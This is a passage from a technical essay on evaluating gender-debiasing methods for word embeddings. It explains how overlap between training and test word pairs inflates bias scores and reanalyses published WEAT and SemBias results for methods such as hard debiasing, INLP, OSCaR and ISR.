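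7. When testing is complete, build the final embedding from all the pairs.

A held-out pair has to be absent from every word list the debiasing method uses. Linear projection needs only the list for the gender subspace. According to Dev and colleagues, hard debiasing needs four more, including lists of the words that train its classifier and the pairs it equalises. If *king*–*queen* is held out but remains on the equalisation list, hard debiasing will equalise it directly and the test result will be perfect.

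Some methods choose words automatically. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) first removes the he–she direction and then collects the most biased words in the vocabulary. It trains a classifier to separate the male-biased words from the female-biased ones, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this up to 35 times. *VERB* describes a version that takes the 0.5% of words at each end of the he–she direction. A held-out word such as *actress* could easily be among them even if nobody listed it, so the tester must exclude held-out words from the vocabulary the method searches.

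Hard debiasing leaves gendered words alone, but it relies on a classifier to identify them. If the tester removes *queen* from the classifier's training words, the classifier may label it neutral, and the method will then remove the gender component from its vector and rescale the vector. The tester can keep this from affecting the test by taking the held-out words' vectors from the original embedding and the neutral words' vectors from the debiased one. This only works if both embeddings use the same coordinates, which they don't when a method trains new vectors from scratch.

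**Choosing k.** A tester who tries several values of k on the held-out pairs and reports the best result has used those pairs for training. The tester can set aside a third group of pairs for choosing k, but splitting 20 pairs three ways leaves very few in each group.

Nested cross-validation uses the pairs more efficiently. Suppose there are ten training groups and five held-out groups. The tester leaves out one training group, estimates the subspace from the other nine, and records how much each value of k removes from the group left out. After doing this for all ten, the tester chooses the k at which the average stops rising, estimates the subspace again from all ten groups, and runs the final test on the five held-out groups. Choosing k takes only ten principal component analyses, because each one gives the results for every k. For INLP, the same procedure could require training 350 classifiers.

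The gap between the training score and the held-out score estimates the leakage. This estimate is rough if the two sets contain different kinds of words, such as pronouns for training and royal titles for testing. The tester can check whether this difference explains the gap by swapping the two sets and repeating the experiment. If the score is better in both runs on the pairs the method learned from, leakage is the likely reason.

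Held-out pairs also contain useful information about gender, so there is no reason to leave them out when building the final embedding. In the simple model with s² = 1, training on 15 pairs instead of 10 raises the share removed from new pairs from 45% to 47%. The held-out score therefore slightly underestimates the final embedding's performance. The tester should still report that score, because no held-out pairs remain for computing a new one.

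### An example with 42 pairs

When Dev and colleagues ran hard debiasing, they equalised a shortened version of the 2016 list and printed its 42 pairs. These pairs show how few independent groups a long list can contain.

Seven pairs are poor candidates because they differ in more than gender or do not refer to people: *monastery*–*convent*, *priest*–*nun*, *testosterone*–*estrogen*, *fella*–*granny*, *fraternity*–*sorority*, *colt*–*filly* and *gelding*–*mare*. The other 35 form 15 groups. One possible division uses ten groups for training and five for testing:

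| Kind of word | Training groups | Held-out groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | *he*–*she*, *his*–*her*, *himself*–*herself* | None |
| General words for people | *men*–*women*; *boys*–*girls* and *schoolboy*–*schoolgirl*; *males*–*females* | *gentlemen*–*ladies*; *dudes*–*gals* |
| Family | *dad*–*mom*, *father*–*mother* and related forms; *son*–*daughter*, *grandson*–*granddaughter* and their plurals; *brother*–*sister* and its plural; *uncle*–*aunt*; *husbands*–*wives* | *grandpa*–*grandma*; *nephew*–*niece* |
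| Roles and titles | *chairman*–*chairwoman* and four similar pairs | *king*–*queen*, *kings*–*queens*, *prince*–*princess* |

This gives 27 training pairs and 8 held-out pairs, counting capitalised forms separately. The groups differ in size, and the words for parents alone account for six pairs. To keep larger groups from dominating the gender subspace, the tester can put the male word first in every pair, then average the pair differences within each group before computing the subspace. Dev and colleagues' list needs this reordering because it has *wives* before *husbands*. The test should also give each held-out group equal weight.

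The tester then removes the held-out pairs from the equalisation list and their words from the classifier's training list. The classifier's list that Dev and colleagues printed also contains *nephews*, *nieces*, *dude*, *gal* and *princes*. The tester has to remove these too, because they are other forms of held-out words.

A purely random split would have kept few of these groups intact. If a tester held out 21 of the 42 pairs at random and *dad*–*mom* was among them, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the five pairs related to it was in the training set.

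The grouping requires judgement. A stricter tester might put *nephew*–*niece* with *uncle*–*aunt* because the words often occur together. In the division above, the pronouns form a single group, so the test set contains none. Testing whether a subspace learned from nouns works for pronouns requires a different design.

### Fixed, repeated and leave-one-out splits

Four designs are common, and each has a different cost when there are only 10 to 25 pairs.

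| Design | How it works | Main cost with 10 to 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | The tester holds out the same pairs throughout | The result depends heavily on which few pairs are in the test set |
| Repeated random splits | The tester divides the groups many times and averages the results | The test sets overlap, so many splits do not amount to many independent tests |
| Leave-one-group-out | Each group serves once as the test set | Each result depends on a single group and can vary widely |
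| Separate test list | The tester trains on all the defining pairs and tests on words from another source | The new words are often rare, and some may already be on the training list |

A fixed split is the simplest option and tests one specific embedding, which others can download and check. The other two ways of splitting the list produce a slightly different embedding each time, so their average result measures the debiasing procedure rather than any one embedding. A fixed split is the natural choice for comparing published embeddings, provided the tester publishes the list.

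Holding out many pairs does little harm to the training. In the simple model with s² = 1, training on 10 of 20 unrelated pairs removes 45% of a new pair's difference, compared with 47.5% when training on 19. With only 10 pairs in total, training on 5 removes 42% and training on 9 removes 45%. The main difficulty with short lists is therefore that they leave few pairs for testing.

Repeated random splits reduce the influence of one lucky or unlucky draw. With 15 groups, there are 3,003 ways to hold out five. A program can try several hundred of them quickly if the method is linear projection. The spread of the results shows how much the choice of pairs matters. Xiao and Li use a related design, five-fold cross-validation, in which each item is in the test set exactly once.

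Leave-one-group-out makes the best use of a short list because it tests each group in turn and trains on all the others. In the example above, it would take 15 rounds, including one that tests pronouns. The average InBias score over these rounds is not comparable with a score from a larger test set. If a neutral word is closer to the male word by 0.02 in one pair and closer to the female word by 0.02 in another, its average score over two separate tests is 0.02, but its score in a single test with both pairs is 0. The scores before and after debiasing must therefore come from the same rounds.

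This design has precedents in research on analogies. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) tested whether a program could learn a relation from many word pairs instead of one. Each relation had 50 pairs, and one relation was male–female, with pairs such as *actor*–*actress*. They held out two pairs at a time, learned the relation from the other 48, and used the result to complete the held-out pairs. They noted that holding out one pair at a time would leave the most pairs for training but take longer.

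One of Drozd and colleagues' methods averages the pair differences, much as debiasing methods do to find a gender direction. With GloVe vectors, its accuracy on a group of ten relations that includes male–female was 44.8%, compared with 31.5% for using one pair at a time. The average excluded the test pairs, so memorising them cannot explain the improvement. They also cautioned against relying on one pair because Queen is also a band, so *queen* occurs in many contexts where *king* does not.

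A separate test list avoids giving up training pairs, but the obvious pairs are usually on the training list already, which leaves words such as *millionairess* and *murderess*. These are rare, so their vectors are unreliable, and people often use the male counterpart for women too. Pairs also recur across lists. Dev and colleagues used a test list of 59 pairs, including these rare ones, and six of the 59 are also among their 42 equalised pairs. Removing the overlap can leave very few pairs. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that only two of the 22 defining pairs in one benchmark were new to the methods under test.

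### How researchers have handled overlap

Some researchers have tried to keep training and test words apart when comparing several debiasing methods. The methods use word lists of very different lengths, so strict separation affects some of them more than others.

Dev and colleagues faced this problem when they compared linear projection, hard debiasing and INLP with their own method, OSCaR. OSCaR rotates word vectors by varying amounts to make the gender direction perpendicular to an occupation direction, rather than removing the gender direction. All four methods started from the he–she direction, but hard debiasing and INLP also used long lists of gendered words that overlapped with the test words. Dev and colleagues allowed the overlap because the developers of those two methods recommend the lists, but acknowledged that it may have improved the methods' scores.

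This choice should make the comparison harder for OSCaR. In a WEAT comparison of stereotypically male and female occupations, the effect size was 1.768 before debiasing, 0.618 after linear projection, 0.495 after INLP, 0.241 after hard debiasing and 0.235 after OSCaR. If the overlap helped hard debiasing, OSCaR's real advantage over it would be larger than the measured 0.006.

The printed word lists also overlap for OSCaR, although Dev and colleagues state that they do not. *Nurse* is one of the ten occupations that define OSCaR's occupation direction and one of the six in the WEAT test. OSCaR's lead over hard debiasing is only 0.006, so this one word could account for it.

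The lists also show why removing exact matches is not enough. Dev and colleagues describe their equalisation list as filtered. It no longer contains *man*–*woman*, *boy*–*girl* or *male*–*female*, but it still has *men*–*women*, *boys*–*girls* and *males*–*females*. It also has *brother*–*sister*, *his*–*her* and *son*–*daughter*, and all six words are on the printed WEAT list. Each of the 14 gendered words on the WEAT list is either on the equalisation list or has a closely related word there.

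Dev's (2020) doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes the same comparison differently. It describes removing all the WEAT words, and the words used in a test on whole sentences, from the lists that hard debiasing and INLP learn from. Words from the 59-pair list stayed in because removing them all would have hampered both methods. Yet the WEAT scores in the thesis and the paper are identical to three decimal places, so the two descriptions cannot both be right for these scores. The printed lists fit the paper's version better. Readers can check which words were removed only if researchers publish the exact lists used for each score.

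The thesis also contains a test that is unreliable because it uses the training pair. Dev measured how strongly other gendered words were still associated with *he* or *she*, using a version of WEAT in which a high score means that the embedding has kept useful information about gender. After linear projection along the he–she direction, the score was 0.385. Dev explains that projection makes *he* and *she* practically identical, so the result is probably random. Random word sets gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.33, which fits this explanation.

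*VERB*, which presents a tool for visualising debiasing methods, takes more precautions. Its new method searches for the gender direction whose removal lowers a WEAT score the most. Because WEAT guides the search, the same WEAT test would not fairly measure the method's success. The researchers therefore built the direction from first names, such as *Jack* and *Susan*, and replaced the occupations in the WEAT test with adjectives, such as *strong* and *brave* for men and *pretty* and *shy* for women.

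On the changed test, the effect size was 1.587 before debiasing, 0.902 with the new method, and 1.102 with a simpler method that takes the difference between the average male name and the average female name. The new method therefore improved the score even on adjectives that had not guided its search. But the researchers mention changing only the stereotyped words. If the gendered words stayed the same, the search may have adapted to them, and part of the new method's advantage could come from leakage.

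A second test in the same study, the Embedding Coherence Test introduced by Dev and Phillips, shows the problem that using names prevented. The test averages the vectors for a set of male words to get m and the vectors for a set of female words to get f. It ranks occupations by their similarity to m and again by their similarity to f, then measures how well the two rankings agree. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

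If a tester removes the direction m − f from every word, m and f become the same vector, and the score is 1 whatever the words mean. The researchers point out that the simple averaging method would have scored 1 if they had trained it on the gendered words in the test. When they trained it on names instead, the score rose from 0.773 to 0.912. With shared words, the improvement would have been 0.227 instead of 0.139. Some of that difference may come from names being a different kind of word, rather than from leakage.

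## What changed in experiments when test words were held out

Several researchers, unlike Bansal and colleagues, have published scores for both the words used in debiasing and held-out words. Most methods did worse on the held-out words, sometimes by a wide margin. But the two tests usually differed in other ways, which account for part of the gap.

### The same word lists with and without a split

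The most direct comparison comes from Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*. They proposed a method called iterative subspace rectification (ISR). Like OSCaR, on which it builds, ISR rotates word vectors instead of deleting a direction. It needs four word lists, such as male, female, career and family words, and works as follows:

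1. Average the vectors in each list. The male average minus the female average gives a gender vector v₁, and the career average minus the family average gives a second vector v₂.
2. Move the origin of the space to the mean of the four averages.
3. Rotate the words within the plane that contains v₁ and v₂. Words that point along v₂ turn until they are nearly at right angles to v₁, while words that point along v₁ hardly move.
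4. Move the origin back and start again from step 1. Aboagye and colleagues used ten rounds, although two to four are usually enough.

At the end, v₁ · v₂ is 0 for the lists that ISR used. WEAT measures almost the same quantity. For vectors of length 1, the top half of the WEAT effect size is

(average of s over X) − (average of s over Y) = (x̄ − ȳ) · (ā − b̄)

where the bars denote the average vectors of the four test lists. If the test uses the same lists as ISR, this is v₂ · v₁, and a WEAT score near zero follows from the arithmetic. The match is not exact in practice because GloVe vectors differ in length. In a test of gendered words against pleasant and unpleasant words, v₁ · v₂ fell to 0.000 within three rounds, and the WEAT score fell from 0.610 to 0.026.

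Aboagye and colleagues needed longer lists to find out how ISR performs on other words. They took related categories from LIWC, a dictionary that groups words by psychological theme, and kept the 100 words closest to the average of each short list. They then tested every method in two experiments. In one, they debiased and tested on the full lists. In the other, they split each list at random, debiased with one half and computed WEAT on the other. They repeated the split ten times and published the average.

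Six of the eight comparisons involve gendered words or gendered first names. The table below gives the scores for gendered words against career and family words, and the average over all six. "Repeated OSCaR" means running OSCaR for several rounds, and "one round of ISR" means stopping ISR after its first round.

| Method | Career–family, no split | Career–family, split | Average of six, no split | Average of six, split |
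|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.8455 | 0.9079 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ISR | 0.0116 | 0.3734 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Repeated OSCaR | 0.0384 | 0.3658 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| INLP | 0.1218 | 0.1838 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| OSCaR | 0.2296 | 0.5400 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.4219 | 0.6634 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| One round of ISR | 0.4735 | 0.6670 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Linear projection | 0.5793 | 0.6114 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

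Without a split, ISR removes 99% of the career–family score and ranks first. With a split, it removes 59% and ranks third, behind INLP and, by a small margin, repeated OSCaR. INLP's reduction falls only from 86% to 80%, which puts it first. ISR also drops from first to third on the average of the six comparisons, where repeated OSCaR ranks first with a split.

Methods that can fit their word lists more closely generally lose more when test words are held out. On average, linear projection, which removes a single direction, drops from removing 67% of the score to removing 59%. INLP, which can remove 35 directions, drops from 90% to 72%, and ISR, which works on the same quantity that WEAT measures, drops from 99% to 60%. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which inflation grew with the number of directions removed. Hard debiasing fits the pattern less well, since its average hardly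 changes.

Of the 42 scores behind the averages (seven methods, six comparisons), 31 were higher, and therefore worse, with the split, and 11 were lower. For gendered words against pleasant and unpleasant words, linear projection's score fell from 0.0815 without the split to 0.0331 with it. For first names against career and family words, OSCaR's score fell from 0.2117 to 0.0900.

Chance probably explains some of these exceptions. Aboagye and colleagues report the average of the ten splits but not how much the results varied, so readers can't tell whether a difference of 0.05 is unusual. All the printed scores are positive, which suggests that they are absolute values. If so, and if the researchers took absolute values before averaging, variation between splits would raise the average, as it does when a tester averages InBias over separate tests. The scores with a split would then look slightly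 worse than they should, especially those near zero.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers split all four lists, not just the gendered ones. ISR learns from the career and family words as well, so its result could have worsened because of new career words, new gendered words, or both. The comparison is easier to interpret for linear projection and INLP, which learn only from the gendered lists, so any leakage must come from those lists. For ISR, a tester could separate the two sources by splitting only the gendered lists in one experiment and only the other lists in another.

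Two smaller differences also affect the comparison. With the split, each method learns from 50 words per list instead of 100, although according to the simple model this should matter little for lists that long. The description of the split does not mention the equalisation list, so the scores for hard debiasing with a split may still contain leakage. Aboagye and colleagues also suspect that some words are irreplaceable in defining a concept, which would make any split noisy.

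Overlap between training and test words can also inflate a score that measures what debiasing preserves. Aboagye and colleagues measured how distinct male and female words remain by splitting each list in half and running WEAT on the four halves. A high score means the two groups are still easy to tell apart. For first names, the score was 1.904 before debiasing, 1.912 after hard debiasing and 1.089 after linear projection. Hard debiasing appears to preserve the distinction fully only because it does not project the words used to define its gender subspace. The researchers point out that its effect on other words would be similar to that of linear projection.

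### Removing the overlap from standard tests

Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez started from tests that other researchers already use. They found all 40 gendered test words on the debiasing list, which has only 44 words. A tester can't solve this problem by deleting the shared words, because that would leave either no gendered words in the test or only four words on the debiasing list.

They therefore built new lists, following rules for which words may appear where:

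| Role in debiasing | Neutral words in the test | Gendered words in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Words that the method debiases | All | None |
| Words that the method learns gender from | None | None |
| Gendered words that the method leaves alone | None | All |

The rule against learning from gendered test words prevents leakage, while the other rules prevent different mistakes. For example, *maid*, *heroine*, *mistress*, *womanizer* and *hellion* were on the list of words to leave alone but also among the supposedly neutral test words, so the test penalised methods for bias in words they had deliberately left unchanged.

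To get enough gendered words, Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez combined the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues with another published list and pairs from dictionaries, for a total of 24 pairs. They manually ranked the pairs by how well each represents gender, then used the odd-ranked pairs for training and held out the even-ranked ones.

This gives two sets of 12 pairs of similar quality, which a random draw might not. But it also tends to put related pairs in different sets, because similar pairs are likely to have neighbouring ranks. If the pairs are printed in ranked order, *mother*–*father* is a training pair and *mom*–*dad* is held out. The split would also separate *her*–*him* from *herself*–*himself*, and *princess*–*prince* from *queen*–*king*. Some leakage would then remain in the held-out scores.

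The experiment tested four debiasing methods on GloVe vectors, using six bias scores. The methods included hard debiasing and double hard debiasing, which first removes a direction related to word frequency. Another method, repulsion attraction neutralisation (RAN), also changes which words are close to each other, so that biased words no longer cluster together.

The fourth method, half-sibling regression, comes from Yang and Feng (2019), in *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*. It approximates each neutral word by a weighted sum of gendered words and subtracts the result. If the columns of D are the vectors of the gendered words and w is a neutral word, the method computes

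a = (DᵀD + αI)⁻¹ Dᵀw

w′ = w − Da

where a contains the weights. The reasoning is that neutral and gendered words have little in common except gender, so gender is what the weighted sum will mostly capture. The constant α, which Yang and Feng set to 60, keeps the weights small. This is essential because the method uses 446 gendered words, whose vectors will normally span all 300 dimensions. With α close to 0, the weighted sum would match every neutral word almost exactly and the subtraction would leave almost nothing.

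The table shows how much each method lowered the WEAT score. Before debiasing, the score on the original test words was 0.845. "Shared list" means all methods learned from the same 44 words.

| Method | Own lists | Own lists, overlap removed | Shared list, overlap kept | Whole protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 0.756 | 0.458 | 0.673 | 0.376 |
| Double hard debiasing | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.648 | 0.317 |
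| Half-sibling regression | 0.647 | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.236 |
| RAN | 0.677 | 0.324 | 0.677 | 0.324 |

Removing the overlap shrank the improvement for every method, by 39% for hard debiasing and by 64% for half-sibling regression. These drops don't establish how much leakage there was, because the test words also changed and Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez do not give the new words' scores before debiasing. On the original words, hard debiasing reduced the score of 0.845 by 0.756, or about 89%. On the new words, it reduced the score by 0.458. That would be about 90% if the new words started at 0.51, which would show no sign of leakage, but only 54% if they also started at 0.845.

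Other scores suggest that the starting point did move. Relative norm distance compares how far neutral words are from the average male word and from the average female word. Hard debiasing lowered it by 0.177 on the original words and by 0.325 on the new ones. The original words started at only 0.183, so the new words probably started higher. The WEAT effect size, which adjusts for the spread of the associations, also fell slightly more without the overlap, by 0.556 instead of 0.519. Taken alone, these two scores would suggest that hard debiasing works better on held-out words.

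On five of the six scores for half-sibling regression, removing the overlap alone gave the same result as the whole protocol. This suggests that the method learned from the same 12 pairs in both cases, instead of from its own list of 446 words. Its improvement had already dropped to 0.385 when it learned from the shared list of 44 words, with the overlap still in place. Much of the fall from 0.647 to 0.236 may therefore come from a shorter training list.

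Comparing the last two columns avoids some of these problems, because in each column all the methods learn from the same words. Under the whole protocol, the four improvements are between 39% and 52% smaller than with the shared list. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could a lower starting score, which would affect all four methods similarly. Publishing the pre-debiasing scores would largely settle the question.

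Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez mainly wanted to know whether controlling the word lists makes methods easier to compare. For each of six scores, they computed the standard deviation of the four methods' results. They then averaged these standard deviations and used a t-test to compare the average with the one from the original setting.

| Setting | Average standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
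| Own lists | 0.162 | Not applicable |
| Overlap removed | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Shared list | 0.092 | 0.16 |
| Whole protocol, vector lengths restored after debiasing | 0.053 | 0.04 |
| Whole protocol, vectors rescaled before debiasing | 0.061 | 0.08 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change of setting had no effect. Removing the overlap had no statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers call the result for the whole protocol (p = 0.04) significant, but their stated threshold is 0.005. They may have meant the more usual 0.05.

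Even a clear reduction in spread would not show that the new scores are more accurate, because halving every improvement also halves the differences between methods, at least approximately. The results do show that the choice of lists can matter more than leakage. Double hard debiasing improved from 0.058 to 0.648 with the shared lists, mainly because its original version debiases only 2,000 words.

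### SemBias and its 40 unseen items

The longest-running comparison of seen and unseen pairs uses SemBias, a test that Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, created to evaluate their own method. Each item contains four word pairs:

- one pair that differs in gender by definition, such as *waiter*–*waitress*
- one pair that reflects a stereotype, such as *doctor*–*nurse*
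- two pairs with no connection to gender, such as *dog*–*cat* and *cup*–*lid*.

A program computes the difference vector of each pair and picks the pair whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to *he* minus *she*. The correct answer is the pair that differs in gender by definition. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Unlike WEAT or direct bias, SemBias gives a higher score to an embedding that keeps gender in words such as *waitress*, as long as gender is weaker in stereotyped pairs.

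Zhao and colleagues combined each of 22 defining pairs with each of 20 stereotyped pairs to make 440 items. Two of the defining pairs were not on the list of seed words that their method learned from, so the 40 items containing them form a subset for testing how well a method generalises. These are the last 40 items in the data file, according to *gn_glove*, the online repository by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues that also contains the seed words.

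Several later studies report scores on both the full set and the subset. Subtracting the subset's results from the full set's gives the score on the 400 items whose defining pairs are on the seed list. The table uses results from Kaneko and Bollegala's *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, and from Yang and Feng for half-sibling regression. All the methods use GloVe and the same Wikipedia text.

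| Method | All 440 items | 400 items with seed pairs | 40 items with new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 80.2% | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| Half-sibling regression | 85.9% | 93.5% | 10.0% |
| Gender-preserving debiasing | 84.3% | 86.3% | 65.0% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 100% | 75.0% |

Kaneko and Bollegala's gender-preserving debiasing trains a neural network to rewrite the vectors so that gender remains in listed male and female words but not in stereotyped ones. GN-GloVe, by Zhao and colleagues, trains new vectors from scratch, reserving one of the 300 coordinates for gender and pushing the male and female seed words apart along it. This helps explain the perfect score on the seed pairs.

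GloVe without debiasing, in the first row, uses no seed list, but it still scores 25 percentage points lower on the two new pairs because they are harder. A low score on this subset is therefore not evidence of leakage by itself, and a tester should look at how much each score changes after debiasing.

On this measure, hard debiasing gains 7.5 points on the seed pairs and loses 32.5 on the new ones, while half-sibling regression gains 11 and loses 47.5. Yang and Feng highlight that their method, half-sibling regression, has the best full-set score among those that modify an existing embedding, but it has the worst score on the new pairs, well below random guessing. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that GN-GloVe does not generalise well to the new pairs, but it gains 17.5 points over the original GloVe on both sets. It got all 400 seed-pair items right, so it could not have gained more there.

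The large losses occur because half-sibling regression leaves its list of 446 gendered words unchanged and weakens gender in every other word, which it treats as neutral. This helps with the seed pairs, because the stereotyped pairs they compete against become less similar to *he* minus *she*. The two new pairs are not on the list, so the method weakens gender in them too, and they stop looking like gendered pairs. Hard debiasing does the same to any gendered word that its classifier fails to recognise.

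This is leakage in the sense that the full-set score benefits from the listed words. The score hides the fact that debiasing removed gender from words such as *waitress* that should have kept it. In the WEAT experiments, the hidden fault was that a method left too much bias when tested with other gendered words. Wrongly removing gender may matter more to someone who wants to use the embedding for translation, for example.

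### Limits of the SemBias subset

The 40 test items are not independent because they contain only two new pairs. Each pair appears in 20 items, where its cosine with *he* minus *she* stays the same and only its competitors change. A high cosine makes the pair win nearly every time, and a low one makes it lose nearly every time. A score of 50% could mean that both pairs win half their items, or that one always wins and the other never does. Kaneko and Bollegala report significance tests based on Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume independent items, so the real uncertainty is much larger than those intervals indicate.

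The score can easily vary even for the same method. For hard debiasing of GloVe, Zhao and colleagues found 25.0% on the subset (10 of 40 items correct), and Yang and Feng found 32.5% (13 items). Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, found 50.0% (20 items). All three report 57.5% before debiasing, so the difference must come from how they carried out hard debiasing.

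The published error figures also disagree. According to Zhao and colleagues, hard-debiased GloVe chose a stereotyped pair in 27.5% of the subset items and an unrelated pair in 47.5%. Kaneko and Bollegala report 47.5% stereotyped and 27.5% unrelated. The first set of figures suggests that the method mostly lost gender information, while the second suggests that it mostly left stereotypes in place.

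The SemBias subset holds out word pairs but not the direction used to score them. Every item compares pairs with *he* minus *she*, which nearly all debiasing methods use. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) attributes the strong SemBias scores of hard debiasing and RAN to their direct use of that direction, but does not test this explanation experimentally. A researcher could test it by repeating SemBias with a direction computed from other held-out pairs.

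**Whether a pair is new depends on the method.** The two pairs are absent from the seed list of Zhao and colleagues. Kaneko and Bollegala, Yang and Feng, and Shin and colleagues all took their gendered words from that list, so the subset suits their methods. Hard debiasing has its own lists, and a classifier adds more words to them. Those lists could include the two pairs, and they could lack many of the other 20.

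This problem affects a comparison in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding* by Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023). They tested hard debiasing and soft debiasing, a variant that shrinks the gender component of neutral words while trying to preserve the similarities between all words. Both methods come from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and neither uses the seed list behind SemBias. The table gives the share of correct answers.

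| Embedding | Debiasing | Full set | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | None | 0.826 | 0.600 |
| Word2vec | Soft | 0.823 | 0.700 |
| Word2vec | Hard | 0.795 | 0.500 |
| FastText | None | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| FastText | Soft | 0.777 | 0.500 |
| FastText | Hard | 0.820 | 0.700 |
| GloVe | None | 0.835 | 0.675 |
| GloVe | Soft | 0.770 | 0.525 |
| GloVe | Hard | 0.809 | 0.500 |

For five of the six debiased embeddings, the score fell further on the subset than on the full set. For hard-debiased GloVe, it fell by 0.026 on the full set and by 0.175 on the subset. The exception was soft-debiased word2vec, which improved by 0.100 on the subset, a gain of only four items, and hardly changed on the full set.

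Fersini and colleagues conclude from the subset that all the embeddings generalise badly. But the embeddings without debiasing also score lower there, so debiasing doesn't explain the whole gap. Their comparison between tests is more informative. WEAT results improved greatly after debiasing, for example from 0.41 to 0.01 for hard-debiased GloVe on career and family words, while the share of correct SemBias answers fell. A tester using only WEAT would have missed the damage to gendered words.

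Some methods do well on the new pairs. The best version of the method by Shin and colleagues moves each neutral word to the midpoint between its original vector and a computed counterpart of the opposite gender. It scored 100% on the 440 English items, including the 40 in the subset. The method in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021) beat the original GloVe by almost 40% on the subset. These results show that debiasing does not always harm unlisted gendered words, but they are based on the same two pairs.

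Shin and colleagues also translated SemBias into Spanish and Korean, with human corrections, and tested fastText embeddings. In Spanish, hard debiasing scored 41.8% on the full set and 21.1% on the subset; in Korean, it scored 41.4% and 89.2%. The subset score can therefore be lower or higher than the full-set score, depending on the words.

### The size and direction of the effect

Holding out words usually makes debiasing look worse, but the size of the effect varies by method. In the study by Aboagye and colleagues, the average loss ranges from about 2 percentage points of the original WEAT score for hard debiasing to 39 for ISR, so a tester cannot correct an old score by subtracting a standard amount. The ranking of methods can also change, as it did when ISR lost its lead after the researchers split the lists.

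The figures from Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez lack starting scores, so they are consistent with either a large or a small effect. SemBias gives good evidence that some methods treat listed and unlisted gendered words very differently, but its subset is too small to measure the difference precisely. The loss it shows is mostly of legitimate gender information.

A cleaner experiment would keep the test words fixed and debias the embedding twice. In one run, the training list would include the gendered test words. In the other, an equal number of different gendered words of the same kind would replace them. Both runs would then have the same starting score, neutral words and amount of training data. Repeating this with many choices of test words would give an estimate of leakage that does not depend on a few unusual pairs.

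## How reliable a score from a few held-out pairs is

A held-out score depends on which pairs the tester holds out, and with 20 or fewer defining pairs, one unusual pair can change the result. Aboagye and colleagues tested debiasing methods by splitting word lists in half, but they also gave the main argument against such splits, which is that words are not interchangeable. A bad score may only mean that the training list lacked an important word.

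### The objection that every word is unique

The argument has four steps:

1. A random split is a fair test if the items are independent draws from one population, because both halves then resemble that population.
2. Words are not draws of this kind. Each is, as Aboagye and colleagues put it, "in some sense" irreplaceable and unique.
3. A random split may therefore withhold a word that the method needs in order to define gender properly.
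4. If the method then scores badly on the held-out words, the cause may be the missing word and not the method.

Aboagye and colleagues were also concerned that half of a short list may be too small to define gender or to test anything. Their lists of 100 words mainly address this concern.

Step 2 is largely true, but the assumption in step 1 that the words are a sample from a larger population is not always necessary. If a tester randomly splits a list in half many times, the average score measures how well the method does when it learns from one half of that list and is tested on the other. That result is valid without the assumption. The tester needs it only to extend the result to words outside the list, which are often rarer than the listed ones.

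Whether step 4 excuses a method depends on what its developers claim. Most want debiasing to work on unlisted words, and Aboagye and colleagues call this the larger goal. No list is complete, so users need to know if a method fails whenever its list lacks one particular pair.

Repeated splits can show whether a bad score comes from a pair missing from the training list. If the score is bad only when *he*–*she* is in the test set, that pair is essential and belongs in the training list. If the score is bad in every split, no single missing pair can explain it. Readers can't make this comparison from the averages Aboagye and colleagues published.

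A tester can also stratify the split, which means sorting the groups of related pairs by kind, such as family words and titles, and holding out some groups of each kind. Then neither the training set nor the test set lacks a whole kind. The earlier division of 42 pairs did this for every kind of noun. Pronouns can't be split this way because they form a single group, and the objection is right about them, since nothing can replace them. A reasonable solution is to always keep the pronouns in the training set and draw conclusions only about nouns.

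### When testing on the training pairs is legitimate

Some users care only about a fixed list of words. Suppose a job-search program compares job titles with *he* and *she* and uses no other gendered words. If debiasing makes the two comparisons equal for every title, it has solved the problem for this program. *He*–*she* is then the right pair to report a score on, even though the arithmetic guarantees a good result.

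The score can support a claim only about the word pairs on the list. It would not show that the embedding contains less gender bias in general, or that the program would still work if a developer added *Mr* and *Ms* to the list.

Leakage also does not occur in studies that measure bias in a collection of texts without debiasing, because they have no training pairs. Their results still depend on the choice of words, and most evidence on how much scores differ from pair to pair comes from these studies.

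### Ten pairs and 320 occupations

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, took the ten defining pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues and scored 320 occupations with each pair separately. They used the original Google News embedding, without debiasing. For an occupation w and a pair x–y, they computed three scores:

- the difference in cosines, cos(w, x) − cos(w, y), which is the WEAT association with one word in each set
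- the relational inner product association (RIPA) of Ethayarajh and colleagues, w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖, which is the component of w along the pair difference
- a neighbourhood score, which takes the 100 neutral words closest to w and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female.

The sign of a score gives the direction of the bias, male or female. To measure how often the ten pairs gave the same direction, Zhang and colleagues used kappa, a statistic for agreement between judges:

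κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

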